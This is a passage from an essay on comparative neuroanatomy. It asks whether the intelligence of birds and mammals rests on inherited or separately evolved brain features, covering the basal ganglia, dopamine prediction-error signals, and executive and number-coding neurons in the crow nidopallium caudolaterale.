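Comparisons of more species make the forebrain look even more conserved. He, Streelman and Qiu (2026), in *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs*, combined 300,905 forebrain cells from eleven vertebrates, including lampreys, chickens, zebra finches, mice and humans. They grouped genes that encode similar proteins into 5,419 sets and used the average activity of the genes in each set, to avoid relying on genes with a single counterpart in each species.

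Cells of the same broad type from different species were generally more alike than cells of different types. He and colleagues also scored, from −1 to 1, how similarly each set of genes behaved across ten major cell types in all the species. More than 72% of the sets scored above 0.5, and only 2.5% scored below zero. They concluded that evolution had mostly modified existing cell types instead of producing new ones.

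Nobody doubts that the first amniotes had excitatory neurons, inhibitory neurons and microglia, but this doesn't settle the dispute about birds and mammals. These broad classes differ in thousands of genes and perform basic tasks that every vertebrate brain needs, so an excitatory neuron could change a great deal and still be far more like other excitatory neurons than like an immune cell. He and colleagues also found that excitatory neurons had diverged more than inhibitory ones. In their atlas, the bird's nidopallium and hyperpallium again grouped together, close to the DVR of other reptiles.

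Averaging related genes also hides some of the differences between fine neuron types. One of the sets contains at least twelve transcription factor genes, including *BCL11A* and *BCL11B*, which both help determine how excitatory neurons develop. Two neurons that use different genes from this set could have the same average. Averaging is reasonable for comparing a lamprey with a human, but it removes some of the detail needed to decide whether a neuron in the entopallium corresponds to one in layer 4.

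Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-genome duplication shaped cell-type evolution in the vertebrate brain*, explain why fine cell types may not match one to one between lineages. Cell types can multiply as genes do, when one ancestral type splits into two, which then specialise. If the split happens in one lineage after it has separated from another, both new types correspond to a single type in the other lineage, and neither is the one true match.

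The cerebellar nuclei carry signals out of the cerebellum. Their excitatory neurons all belong to one family that birds and mammals inherited, but the members of that family no longer match one to one between the two groups. Sharks and amphibians have one pair of these nuclei, birds and other reptiles have two, and mammals have three, so mammals have a pair with no separate counterpart in birds. The chicken also has a small area among its nuclei that does not correspond directly to any in the mouse.

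Zhu and colleagues found the same contrast when they compared whole brains from humans, mice, lizards and lampreys. They grouped the cells of each brain into between 141 and 241 clusters and used SAMap to match the clusters across species. About 91% of the mutual matches among non-neuronal cells linked clusters from the same broad family, compared with about 76% among neurons.

Genome duplication may have supplied genes for new cell types. Early vertebrates duplicated their entire genome, and the ancestors of jawed vertebrates did so again, both more than 450 million years ago. After a duplication, the two copies of a gene can divide its original functions between them. Vertebrates, for example, have three copies of a gene called *SoxE*. One copy, *Sox9*, helps to make astrocytes, which support neurons, while another, *Sox10*, controls the cells that insulate nerve fibres. Amphioxus, a small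 marine relative that separated from the vertebrates before the duplications, has similar support cells that use a single *SoxE* gene together with other genes that vertebrates now use in separate cell types.

Zhu and colleagues attributed about 78% of the changes in how cell types use duplicated genes to the genes dividing their existing roles and 21% to the genes gaining new ones, though their method may detect divided roles more easily. They also caution that genome duplication does not guarantee new cell types, because other lineages have duplicated their genomes without any known burst of innovation.

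The gene copies remained useful long after the duplications. The cerebellar nuclei multiplied at least 150 million years later, yet 13 of 20 established markers for their excitatory neurons are among these copies. Birds and mammals inherited the same copies from the first amniotes. If the excitatory neurons of the pallium diversified in the same way, a crow and a chimpanzee could each have neuron types that the first amniotes lacked, formed by dividing up the same inherited genes. Such neurons would have evolved in parallel, and a search for exact counterparts would miss the inherited genes they share.

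## The basal ganglia and learning from reward

The basal ganglia, a group of structures below the pallium that consist mainly of inhibitory neurons, help an animal choose between actions and learn which ones lead to reward. They are the clearest example of something important to intelligence that birds and mammals both inherited. They have changed far less since the first amniotes than the excitatory neurons of the pallium, which have changed so much that biologists still disagree about their ancestry.

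### How the basal ganglia select actions

Centres in the midbrain and brainstem control basic movements, such as walking or turning the eyes. When an animal is at rest, the output neurons of the basal ganglia fire constantly and inhibit these centres, as *The Basal Ganglia Downstream Control of Action* (2024) describes. An action begins when the output neurons that inhibit its motor centre stop firing.

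Signals from the pallium and thalamus enter the basal ganglia through the striatum. Most striatal neurons are inhibitory and send long fibres to other parts of the basal ganglia. They belong to two types, which form two pathways with opposite effects.

In the direct pathway, striatal neurons inhibit the output neurons, which then stop inhibiting the motor centre, and the movement can start. In the indirect pathway, striatal neurons inhibit the external part of the globus pallidus, which normally restrains the output neurons, partly through the subthalamic nucleus. The output neurons then fire more and suppress movement. When a chick sees a seed, for example, the direct pathway might release a peck while the indirect pathway holds back a step.

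The pallium can also stop an action that has already begun, by exciting the subthalamic nucleus, which excites the output neurons. Branches of the output neurons' fibres carry a copy of each command to the thalamus, which relays it to the pallium and striatum.

Neurons in the midbrain supply the striatum with dopamine, a chemical that makes direct-pathway neurons easier to activate and indirect-pathway neurons harder to activate. Dopamine also changes the strength of the connections between the pallium and the striatum, so after an action turns out well, the same situation can trigger it more easily.

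### The basal ganglia of lampreys

Lampreys are jawless, eel-like fish whose lineage separated from that of jawed vertebrates about 560 million years ago. *Evolution of the Subcortical Circuits Controlling Goal-Directed Behaviour* (Stephenson-Jones, 2012) reports that the lamprey basal ganglia include a striatum, both parts of the globus pallidus and a subthalamic nucleus, with direct and indirect pathways. Researchers identified these by labelling chemicals in the neurons, tracing their fibres and recording their electrical activity.

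In both lampreys and mammals, the striatal neurons of the direct pathway contain the small signalling molecule substance P, and those of the indirect pathway contain another, enkephalin. Selecting actions doesn't obviously require this arrangement, so it is better evidence of common descent than the existence of two opposing pathways. According to *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution*, the connections in the striatum also behave alike in lampreys and rodents. When signals arrive in quick succession, signals from the thalamus have less and less effect, while signals from the pallium have more and more.

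*The Dopamine D2 Receptor Gene in Lamprey, Its Expression in the Striatum* points out that the two parts of the globus pallidus are intermingled in lampreys and birds but separate in mammals. The intermingled arrangement probably came first and later changed in mammals.

Grillner, Robertson and Stephenson-Jones (2013) conclude in *The evolutionary origin of the vertebrate basal ganglia* that the structure and function of the basal ganglia have lasted for some 560 million years. Sten Grillner supervised Stephenson-Jones's research, so this is not an independent assessment, but sequencing by another group supports their conclusion. In the atlas of eleven vertebrates by He and colleagues, the main striatal neurons grouped together across species, from lampreys to humans. These neurons shared several transcription factors, including *FOXP2*, which is better known for its role in human speech.

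### The renaming of the bird brain in 2004

The basal ganglia of birds were long hard to recognise because anatomists had given similar names to most of the forebrain. *Revised Nomenclature for Avian Telencephalon and Some Related Brainstem Nuclei* (Reiner, Perkel and colleagues, 2004) traces these names to Ludwig Edinger, a German anatomist who studied brain evolution around 1900. Edinger and his followers thought that the brain had evolved by adding new parts to old ones. In their view, fish had an old striatum, or "paleostriatum", and later animals added a "neostriatum". They thought birds then added a "hyperstriatum", while mammals expanded the pallium into the neocortex.

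Shimizu explains in *Why Can Birds Be So Smart?* that the names implied birds had huge basal ganglia capable only of simple, unlearned behaviour. Karten's work on connections later helped correct the anatomical error. The view of their function was also wrong, since the basal ganglia are central to learning.

Karten and William Hodos already doubted the old names when they published an atlas of the pigeon brain in 1967, but they kept the names because other researchers used them so widely. Later atlases used the same names. In July 2002, specialists met at Duke University in North Carolina to agree on replacements, which Reiner and colleagues published two years later. The table lists the main changes.

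| Old name | New name | Division of the forebrain |
|---|---|---|
| Upper parts of the hyperstriatum | Hyperpallium | Pallium |
| Ventral hyperstriatum | Mesopallium | Pallium |
| Neostriatum | Nidopallium | Pallium |
| Most of the archistriatum | Arcopallium | Pallium |
| Most of the lobus parolfactorius | Medial striatum | Basal ganglia |
| Paleostriatum augmentatum | Lateral striatum | Basal ganglia |
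| Paleostriatum primitivum | Globus pallidus | Basal ganglia |

The specialists used the mammalian names for the basal ganglia because they considered the evidence of homology strong enough. Matches between areas of the pallium and particular parts of the mammalian brain were still uncertain, so they chose names for those areas that did not imply any.

That evidence came from embryos as well as adults. In both birds and mammals, the striatum develops from a region below the pallium where *Dlx1* and *Dlx2* are active but *Nkx2.1* is not. The globus pallidus develops from a neighbouring region where *Nkx2.1* is also active. In adults of both groups, the striatum receives dense dopamine input, and its neurons contain either substance P or enkephalin. Turtles and crocodilians have a counterpart of the substantia nigra pars reticulata, an output structure of the basal ganglia, and all orders of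 reptiles have the main groups of dopamine neurons.

The evidence on the basal ganglia is therefore easier to interpret than the conflicting evidence on the DVR. Their connections, embryonic origin and distribution across species all point to inheritance from a common ancestor. Zaremba and colleagues later added single-cell evidence almost by accident, when some striatal tissue came away with the chicken pallium they were dissecting. This tissue included neurons that matched each of the two main neuron types in the mouse striatum.

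Birds have still modified what they inherited. In mammals, striatal neurons that project to the substantia nigra are mixed with those that project to the globus pallidus, but in birds the first group is mostly in the medial striatum and the second mostly in the lateral striatum. Reiner and colleagues therefore did not equate these two areas with the caudate nucleus and putamen, the two main parts of the mammalian striatum.

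### Reward prediction error

To learn from rewards, an animal has to compare what it gets with what it expected. The difference is the reward prediction error. Wen, Ogura and Matsushima (2016), in *Striatal and Tegmental Neurons Code Critical Signals for Temporal-Difference Learning*, give the standard formula:

*δₜ = rₜ + γV(Sₜ) − V(Sₜ₋₁)*

Here *δₜ* is the error at time *t*, *rₜ* is the reward received at that moment, and *V(Sₜ)* is the reward the animal expects to follow from its current situation. *V(Sₜ₋₁)* is what it expected a moment earlier, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The animal then corrects its earlier estimate by a fraction of the error, *α*:

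*V(Sₜ₋₁) ← V(Sₜ₋₁) + αδₜ*

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times and food worth 1 always follows. Let *α* be 0.5 and *γ* be 0.9. At first the light has no value, so the food produces an error of 1 − 0 = 1, and the value of the light rises to 0.5. Next time the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the value rises to 0.75. After many trials, the value of the light is almost 1 and the food causes hardly any error. The light now causes an error of about 0.9, because it is unexpected and predicts food. If the food then fails to arrive, the error is about −1.

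In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found this pattern in the dopamine neurons of monkeys, which fired more when a reward was better than expected and less when it was worse. With training, the neurons' response moved from the reward to the signal that predicted it. Computer scientists had developed the formula partly from psychologists' work on animal learning, and programs using variants of it have since learned to play backgammon and Go.

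Lind's simulated ravens use a learning rule of the same form, with *γ* equal to 1. Lind's explanation of the ravens' choices therefore requires only a kind of learning that their basal ganglia appear well suited to.

### Recordings from chicks and pigeons

Wen and colleagues trained chicks to peck a bar when a coloured light came on. One colour earned four grains of millet, another earned one, and a third earned nothing. The researchers then stopped delivering the four grains and recorded how neurons responded when the expected food did not appear.

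The researchers recorded 25 neurons long enough to classify them, all in parts of the midbrain rich in dopamine cells. Fourteen mainly followed the food received, three followed the food expected, four fitted the prediction error, and four fitted none of these patterns. The striatum also contained neurons of the first three kinds. When the researchers added the signal for food received to an inhibitory signal for expected food, the sum closely resembled the activity of the midbrain error neurons. This suggests how the brain might calculate the error.

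The evidence from chicks for a mammal-like signal is only modest, however. Few neurons fitted the prediction error, and the three kinds blended into one another. The striatal neurons closest to the error pattern also fired when expected food arrived, although the formula gives an error of about zero then.

Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Encoding of Reward Prediction Error Signals*, recorded from the midbrain of three pigeons that were learning to peck a green key for food and ignore a red one. Early in training, the neurons responded mainly to the food. As the birds improved, the response shifted to the green key's light, as it does in monkeys. But the researchers pooled the activity from 16 electrodes, so they could not separate dopamine neurons from their neighbours. They also never withheld an expected reward, so they could not test for the drop in firing that distinguishes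 a prediction error from a learned response to the light.

### Errors in birdsong

The best evidence from birds comes from an experiment that didn't use food as a reward. Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues (2016), in *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, recorded dopamine neurons in zebra finches while making the birds hear mistakes in their own songs. When a bird sang a chosen syllable, a computer played a 50-millisecond burst of song-like sound over it at random, about 44% of the time. When the computer distorted only high-pitched or only low-pitched versions of a syllable, the birds changed its pitch to avoid the distortion.

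The researchers recorded 125 midbrain neurons in 26 birds and found 17 that responded to errors. After a distorted syllable, these neurons fired 75% less on average. When the computer left the syllable undistorted, they fired 77% more on average, just after the moment when the distortion could have occurred. The researchers confirmed that 14 of the 125 neurons sent fibres to Area X, a part of the striatum that songbirds need for learning to sing, and 13 of those 14 responded to errors. More than 95% of the midbrain neurons that connect to Area X release dopamine.

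A further experiment tested whether the response depended on expectation. In ten birds, the computer distorted one syllable about 49% of the time and another about 20%. If an undistorted syllable is worth 1 and a distorted one 0, the bird should expect 0.51 from the first syllable and 0.80 from the second. Hearing them undistorted should then produce prediction errors of 0.49 and 0.20. The neurons responded more strongly to the first, increasing their firing by 67%, compared with 22% for the second.

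The same calculation is less accurate for outcomes that are worse than expected than for those that are better. It predicts errors of −0.51 and −0.80 when the syllables are distorted, so the neurons should have reduced their firing more for the second, but the reductions were similar, at 59% and 63%. Gadagkar and colleagues note that in mammals, too, dopamine responses to disappointing rewards depend only weakly on expectation.

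To check whether the neurons were simply reacting to an unpleasant noise, the researchers played distorted and normal versions of the song to the birds when they were not singing. The neurons did not respond differently to the two versions, so the sounds apparently mattered only when the bird was trying to produce them. The finches were comparing their song with an internal target, so the signal is, strictly speaking, a performance error rather than a reward prediction error.

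Kasdin and Duffy (2025) describe experiments showing that dopamine also changes the song. When researchers activated the dopamine fibres in Area X each time a bird sang a syllable at a high pitch, the bird began to sing it higher. Disrupting dopamine signals there made it harder for birds to adjust their pitch. Song learning seems to use an inherited mechanism for learning from food and other rewards.

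### One learning system in two lineages

Birds and mammals almost certainly inherited the anatomy of their basal ganglia from a common ancestor. The evidence that the first amniotes also used dopamine to signal prediction errors is less direct, since the recordings come from mammals and birds. In lampreys, dopamine neurons respond to conspicuous sights, but this does not show that they compare outcomes with expectations. Even so, birds and mammals have similar signals in corresponding neurons that supply corresponding parts of the brain, and a single origin explains this more simply than two.

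Before the pallium expanded in birds and mammals, it was already connected to the striatum, and dopamine could adjust those connections. New pallial neurons could therefore supply this existing learning system with more detailed information about the world. This may help explain why having more neurons was useful in both lineages.

It also means that similar trial-and-error learning in crows and apes is not evidence that such learning evolved twice, so it counts as one case for the attractor inference.

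Basal ganglia and dopamine systems are not sufficient for intelligence like that of crows or apes. *The Dopaminergic Control of Movement* notes that lampreys have well-developed versions of both but do little beyond swimming, steering, foraging and controlling their posture. Lizards and turtles have the same basic systems, and none is known to solve as wide a range of problems as crows can. Most lineages that inherited these systems never underwent the large increases in neuron number found in birds and mammals.

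The basal ganglia may also have become more elaborate. *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution* proposes that they consist of modules, each with its own striatal and output neurons for one aspect of behaviour, such as eye movements or posture. Animals with more varied behaviour would have more modules. If so, birds and mammals inherited the basic module but probably added many more independently, which would be parallel evolution.

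## The executive areas of birds and mammals

The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the mammalian neocortex, helps an animal keep information in mind, follow rules and hold back unhelpful actions, abilities known as executive functions. Birds have no prefrontal cortex, but the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), an area at the back of their pallium, has much the same role. The two areas grow from different parts of the embryo, so they are the strongest candidates in the forebrain for having evolved separately in birds and mammals.

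### Position and embryonic origin

The NCL is part of the DVR and has no layers. It comes from the ventral pallium of the embryo, whereas the neocortex comes from the dorsal pallium. *Why birds are smart* (Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose, 2024) concludes that the NCL and the prefrontal cortex cannot be homologous.

That conclusion depends on comparing whole embryonic regions. Comparing cell types could still match neurons in the DVR with neurons in the neocortex. Güntürkün and colleagues describe such a comparison by Bradley Colquitt and his team, who studied two areas of the DVR that songbirds use for singing. The transcription factors in the excitatory neurons resembled those of the mammalian ventral pallium, but genes more closely tied to the neurons' activity resembled those of the neocortex. Transcription factors are probably the better guide to ancestry, so the comparison favours separate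 origins. However, the neurons studied were not from the NCL.

*Telencephalic regulation of the HPA axis in birds*, a review of how the forebrain controls stress hormones, describes a continuing debate over whether the NCL, a part of the nidopallium, most resembles the prefrontal cortex or the basolateral amygdala of mammals. These two mammalian areas exchange signals and have many similar properties. Most of the evidence that the NCL matches the prefrontal cortex concerns working memory and the value of rewards, rather than emotion and stress, which the prefrontal cortex also regulates.

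Güntürkün and colleagues note that crocodiles have a tiny NCL with a dense dopamine supply, so the area probably dates back to the common ancestor of birds and crocodilians. If the NCL and the prefrontal cortex evolved separately, they did so long before crows or apes existed.

### Connections, dopamine and damage

Both areas receive information that other parts of the brain have already processed. In pigeons, Kröner and Güntürkün (1999) found that the NCL exchanges signals with the secondary sensory areas of every sense. It also sends signals to the basal ganglia and to the part of the arcopallium that controls movement.

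Kersten, Moll and colleagues (2024), in *Input and Output Connections of the Crow Nidopallium Caudolaterale*, used fluorescent tracers to map these links in three carrion crows. The connections were broadly the same as in pigeons, which suggests that a different wiring plan in the NCL does not explain why crows are cleverer. They also found one new input, from a cluster of neurons in the hippocampal formation, in all three hemispheres they checked for incoming connections. Güntürkün and colleagues had listed birds' lack of a link between the hippocampus and the prefrontal area as a difference from mammals, but crows seem to have one, at least from the hippocampus to the NCL.

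Midbrain neurons supply both the NCL and the prefrontal cortex with more dopamine than the rest of the pallium. Anatomists use this dense supply to find the NCL. They stain the brain for an enzyme needed to make dopamine and draw the boundary where the stained fibres thin out, so the dense supply is not an independent discovery about the area. It is more informative that the part of the bird pallium with the most dopamine also combines information from different senses and has neurons that hold information in memory.

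The fibres also differ slightly in shape, as some of those in the NCL wrap around single neurons like baskets. *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* suggests that these baskets direct dopamine to particular cells, much as fibres in the prefrontal cortex direct it to particular layers.

The size of the NCL varies among birds. In 2020, von Eugen and colleagues compared its dopamine supply in four species. According to Ruhr University Bochum's summary of the results, the NCL was similar in pigeons and chickens, but in zebra finches and crows it stretched across the whole back of the forebrain and seemed to consist of several distinct parts. The prefrontal cortex is likewise larger and more subdivided in chimpanzees than in rats. Albayrak and colleagues (2026) later described the dopamine supply of the NCL in the Japanese quail, and they too treat the NCL and the prefrontal cortex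 as products of independent evolution.

Kersten and colleagues cite several studies in which inactivating the NCL in pigeons disrupted some executive functions. Güntürkün and colleagues report that studies of damage to the NCL and studies using drugs have both linked it to working memory, the short-term store an animal uses while carrying out a task.

Recordings from neurons support the same conclusion. In *Neural Correlates of Executive Control in the Avian Brain*, Rose and Colombo (2005) showed pigeons a stimulus and then a cue to remember or forget it. After the cue to remember, many NCL neurons kept firing until the test, but after the cue to forget, this activity disappeared and the birds' memory fell to chance.

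### Neurons tuned to number

The most detailed comparisons with monkeys come from single neurons in carrion crows. Ditz and Nieder (2015), in *Neurons selective to the number of visual items in the corvid songbird*, trained two crows to match numbers of dots. A crow saw one to five dots for 0.8 seconds and then, after one second, another display. It had to peck only if the number was the same. The researchers varied the size and position of the dots, and in some displays kept the total area, density or circumference constant, so that the birds could not rely on these cues. The crows were right in about 74% and 78% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

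The researchers recorded 499 NCL neurons, and 98 of them (20%) responded to the number of dots regardless of how the dots looked. Each fired most for one number and less for numbers further from it. When a crow made a mistake, the neurons' response to their preferred number fell to 71% of its usual level, so their activity was probably relevant to the bird's choice.

The crows found numbers harder to tell apart when they were close together, and harder still when both were large. This is what the Weber–Fechner law predicts:

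*S = k log(I)*

Here *I* is the size of a stimulus, *S* is how large it seems, and *k* is a constant. On this scale, the step from one to two is as large as the step from two to four. The neurons' response curves were also more symmetrical on a logarithmic scale than on an ordinary one, as they are in monkeys. But the improvement was small. On a measure of fit where 1 is perfect, the logarithmic scale scored 0.78 and the ordinary one 0.75, and a scale close to the cube root did as well as the logarithmic one.

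A brain could represent number in at least two ways. In a labelled-line code, different neurons respond most strongly to different numbers. In a summation code, each neuron's firing rate rises or falls as the number increases. Ditz and Nieder found a labelled-line code, as other researchers had in monkeys, and suggested that it may be the better solution.

Not all 98 neurons are clear evidence for a labelled-line code. About 60% of them preferred one or five, the ends of the range. A neuron that simply fired more as the number rose would also seem to prefer five, and one that simply fired less would seem to prefer one. The roughly 40% that preferred two, three or four are better evidence.

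Training might have created these neurons. Wagener, Loconsole and colleagues (2018), in *Neurons in the Endbrain of Numerically Naive Crows Spontaneously Encode Visual Numerosity*, tested this with two crows that had learned to match the colour of dots but had never had to judge their number. The birds matched displays at chance level when all the dots were black, so they were not using number. Yet 48 of 403 NCL neurons (12%) were tuned to number. In monkeys without number training, the figures were 13% in one part of the parietal cortex, towards the back of the neocortex, and 14% in the prefrontal cortex.

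Training seems to increase the share of number neurons without creating the code, since the tuning was no sharper in the trained crows. The neurons could be inborn, or they could develop as a young crow sees different numbers of things. Wagener and colleagues lean towards their being inborn because chicks can tell numbers apart within hours of hatching, but they would need recordings from very young crows to confirm it.

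Ditz, Kupferman and Nieder (2018), in *Neurons in the Hippocampus of Crows Lack Responses to Non-spatial Abstract Categories*, found hardly any number neurons in the hippocampus of crows whose NCL contained many. But number coding may not begin in the NCL. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Representation of Numerosity in the Pigeon Entopallium*, recorded from the DVR's visual input area while pigeons matched numbers, and describe a representation of number there.

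### The limits of working memory

Humans, monkeys and crows can keep only a few simple items in mind at once. Balakhonov and Rose (2017), in *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity*, gave two crows a memory test adapted from one for rhesus monkeys and estimated their limit at about four items, similar to the monkeys'. In *Working memory capacity of crows and monkeys arises from similar neuronal computations*, Hahn, Balakhonov and colleagues (2021) used the test again while recording 362 NCL neurons in two crows.

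Each crow saw between two and five coloured squares for 0.8 seconds. After a one-second gap, the squares came back with one colour changed, and the bird had to peck the changed square. With one, two or three squares on the side where the change happened, the crows were right in about 96%, 78% and 58% of trials. Squares on the other side made little difference by themselves. Monkeys show the same pattern, as if each half of the visual field had its own store. Hahn and colleagues put the crows' total capacity at about four items, although their estimate of how many squares the crows remembered peaked at 3.05, with four on the screen.

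The neurons suggested a reason for the limit. When a second square appeared on the same side, the information that they carried about the first square's colour fell by roughly half. Hahn and colleagues explain this by divisive normalisation, in which a neuron's response depends on its own input divided by the activity of the neurons around it. If two squares have equal influence, the response to both is about the average of the responses to each one alone:

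*R₁₂ = (R₁ + R₂) / 2*

Suppose a neuron fires 20 times a second for a red square, 10 times for a blue one in the same place, and 10 times for a green square nearby. Without the green square, the responses to red and blue differ by 10. With it, the neuron fires 15 times for red and 10 times for blue, so the difference is only 5 and the two colours are easier to confuse. Hahn and colleagues measured how far adding a second square moved a neuron's response towards its response to that square alone, on a scale where 0.5 means the two squares have equal influence. They found 0.47 while the squares were visible and 0.50 during the gap after they disappeared, close to what a model based on monkeys predicts.

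Other neurons distinguished colours only when two or more squares were present. Hahn and colleagues suspect that attention gave one square more influence than the other, though they did not test this. In a later experiment, *Neuronal correlates of endogenous selective attention in the endbrain of crows* (2025), a cue marked a position on the screen before the colours appeared. Of 356 NCL neurons, 29% responded only to the cue's position, 4% only to colour and 23% to both. The NCL therefore represents where a crow should attend as well as what it sees.

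NCL neurons also track time. In *A neuronal correlate for time interval estimation in the crow's telencephalon*, Johnston, Kirschhock and Nieder (2025) trained two crows to wait at least 1.5, 3 or 6 seconds before responding, depending on a cue, and found many neurons tuned to time. The crows first matched colours after a short delay, then after longer ones, and finally learned to respond at the right time without a second picture to match.

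### Reported perception

In *A neural correlate of sensory consciousness in a corvid bird*, Nieder, Wagener and Rinnert (2020) looked for neurons whose activity matches what a crow perceives rather than what is on the screen. *Conscious Experience of Stimulus Presence and Absence Is Actively Encoded by Neurons* (Wagener and Nieder, 2024) describes the experiment in detail and reanalyses its data.

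In half the trials, a grey shape appeared for 0.3 seconds on a black screen, and in the other half nothing appeared. The two crows noticed the faintest shapes only about half the time. After 2.5 seconds, the bird saw a red or blue square that indicated how to answer. If the square was red, the bird had to nod if it had seen the shape and keep still if it had not, and if the square was blue, the rule was reversed. The crows could not know in advance which answer would need a nod, so activity during the wait could not simply reflect preparation for a movement.

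Some neurons responded differently to the same faint shape depending on whether the crow later reported it. Of 480 recorded neurons, 155 distinguished bright shapes from an empty screen around the time the shape appeared, and 21 of these (14%) also varied with the crow's report. During the wait, 47 of 165 neurons (28%) varied with the report; 19 of these fired more when the crow reported a shape, and 28 when it reported none.

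A single neuron's firing rate only roughly indicated the report. Wagener and Nieder measured how well it separated "yes" from "no" answers to the faintest shapes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average during the wait was about 0.65.

Nieder and colleagues call this activity a marker of consciousness in birds. But the crows had to remember their answer for 2.5 seconds, so the neurons could represent a decision or a memory without any conscious experience. This would explain why more neurons tracked the crows' report during the wait than while the shape was visible. *Conscious birds* also raises the possibility that the neurons for "nothing there" may exist because the crows had learned to report an absence. The review finds the results compatible with several theories of consciousness and draws no strong conclusion.

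The recordings do not show how this ability originated either. Nieder and colleagues write that its neural basis arose before mammals did or independently in birds. In the University of Tübingen's *Tuebingen researchers show conscious processes in birds brains for the first time*, Nieder says that the last common ancestor of humans and crows may already have been conscious of what it perceived.

### Features that may be hard to replace

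Güntürkün and colleagues try to explain why such different brains work so similarly. They propose that some features are hard to replace, meaning that evolution has few other ways to produce complex cognition. They name four that birds and mammals share:

- many associative neurons, which lie between the sensory and motor areas of the pallium
- an executive area like the prefrontal cortex
- a dense supply of dopamine to the associative areas
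- working-memory activity that changes from moment to moment

The first feature matters because the total number of pallial neurons does not explain why ravens can match chimpanzees. Ravens have about 1.2 billion and chimpanzees 7.4 billion. But crows have roughly as many associative neurons as chimpanzees have prefrontal ones. Güntürkün and colleagues admit that this comparison is unfair to chimpanzees, which also have associative neurons outside the prefrontal cortex.

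The fourth feature is how neurons hold a memory. Newer recordings from monkeys show that in any one trial, prefrontal activity during a delay comes in short bursts, with fast gamma rhythms when the animal takes in something new and slower beta rhythms when it controls what it already holds. Researchers used to think the neurons fired steadily throughout the delay, but the activity only looks steady when averaged over many trials. Güntürkün and colleagues report finding similar bursts in the NCL of crows.

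They leave the layered neocortex off the list because the NCL works without layers. They also describe mammalian features that birds seem to do without. When mammals sleep, rhythms in the hippocampus and neocortex help make memories permanent. Birds lack key parts of this process, yet some species that hide food remember thousands of hiding places. Birds and mammals evidently need not share every feature of a capable brain, which makes the features they do share more interesting.

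But comparing only two lineages cannot show which features intelligence requires and which the two happen to share. Two of the four features, an executive area and its dense dopamine supply, also don't distinguish clever birds from others. Pigeons, chickens and quail have an NCL with a dense dopamine supply, and so do crocodiles, but pigeons learn more slowly than crows and need more examples to grasp an abstract rule. These two features may be necessary for complex cognition but are clearly not enough. The number of associative neurons better explains the difference between crows and pigeons.

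Güntürkün and colleagues call their list speculative and want researchers to test it in many more species. Comparing close relatives that differ in intelligence would be most useful, since they would have inherited mostly the same brain.

### Inherited parts in different places

The argument would be strongest if both lineages had evolved each feature from scratch, but they inherited much of the material from their common ancestor. The table separates what the first amniotes probably had from what seems to have come later.

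| Feature | Probably inherited | Probably evolved separately |
|---|---|---|
| Many associative neurons | A pallium with excitatory and inhibitory neurons | The large increase in number |
| Executive area | Sensory routes into the pallium and routes out to the basal ganglia | The area's position and its role as the main executive centre |
| Dense dopamine supply | Midbrain dopamine neurons and their use in learning from reward | The concentration of fibres in the executive area |
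| Bursts of memory activity | Most types of inhibitory neuron | Unknown |

The dopamine supply is the clearest case. Birds and mammals inherited the same dopamine system. Many of its fibres end in one associative area, at the back of the pallium in birds and at the front in mammals, and this arrangement may be new in each lineage. *Dopamine modulation of learning and memory in the prefrontal cortex*, a review of research on primates, rodents and birds, similarly treats the striatum as homologous in birds and mammals, but the NCL and the prefrontal cortex as alike only in function.

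Even the NCL's location could be partly inherited. The first amniotes might have had an area in the ventral pallium that received signals from several senses and a good supply of dopamine. Birds and crocodilians could have turned it into the NCL, while mammals kept it as part of the amygdala and developed a second such area in the neocortex. The NCL would then be a modified version of an inherited area, and only the prefrontal cortex would be new. This would explain why anatomists find it hard to decide whether the NCL's counterpart is the amygdala or the prefrontal cortex. Lizards and turtles could help to test the idea, because a dopamine-rich area in the same part of their DVR would suggest that the NCL's origins predate the common ancestor of birds and crocodilians.

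"Hard to replace" also has two meanings. If birds and mammals evolved a feature separately, evolution can produce it more than once, which supports the attractor inference. If both inherited the feature from their common ancestor, it may be hard to lose, but that does not show that it would evolve again, so it does not support the inference. Birds and mammals inherited the dopamine neurons themselves, but they probably enlarged their executive areas separately.

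The separate evolution of executive areas is therefore best described as parallel evolution. An area that combines information from the senses and influences action is likely to evolve in a brain that already has basal ganglia, a dopamine system and sensory routes into the pallium. It may be much less likely to evolve in an animal without any of these parts.

### Explaining similar neural codes

Similar activity in crow and monkey neurons could be inherited from a common ancestor, or it could result from the demands of the task or from a general tendency of networks that learn. These explanations overlap, and recordings alone are not always enough to tell them apart.

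Crows and monkeys are unlikely to have inherited a number area from their common ancestor, because the NCL and the prefrontal cortex come from different embryonic regions. But their number code could still depend on small circuits that the first amniotes used elsewhere in the pallium. Ditz and Nieder favour convergent evolution, but mention that the basic circuits of the bird and mammal pallium may have a common origin. Number neurons are scarce in the crow hippocampus, which is also part of the pallium, so pallial tissue does not seem to produce the code automatically.

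Some of the similarity would appear in any brain that could do the task. A crow that has to match the number of dots after a delay needs some record of that number, so researchers should expect some neurons in a memory area to carry it, and their signals to be weaker when the bird makes a mistake. These results show that the NCL takes part in the task, but they provide little evidence about ancestry or the best way to represent number.

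The choice of task also affects how neurons encode information. Hahn and colleagues copied the monkey test and warn that small changes to a task can make a large difference. In a similar task, other researchers found that monkeys' prefrontal neurons carried almost no information about colour and represented location instead. The activity of crow and monkey neurons may therefore look similar partly because the animals learned the same task.

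Divisive normalisation is even weaker evidence of a special link between crows and monkeys, because researchers have also found it in fruit flies. It could be an ancient inheritance or a simple way for many kinds of network to keep their activity within limits. Either way, corvids and primates did not evolve it because they were becoming intelligent.

Training on number cannot have produced the number neurons in untrained crows, and the task gave these birds no reason to keep track of number. However, the crows had seen objects all their lives and had spent many sessions looking at displays of one to five dots. A visual system that learns to tell scenes apart might become sensitive to number without any reward for it.

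Artificial neural networks can serve as a control because they did not inherit neurons from an animal ancestor. If a network trained only to recognise images also develops units tuned to particular numbers, then neither a common ancestor nor selection for counting is needed to explain the code. The match between crows and monkeys would then be poor evidence that intelligence evolved twice. However, this finding would support a narrower version of the attractor inference, in which different learning systems develop similar codes when they have to interpret similar images.

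## Vocal learning and its shared genes

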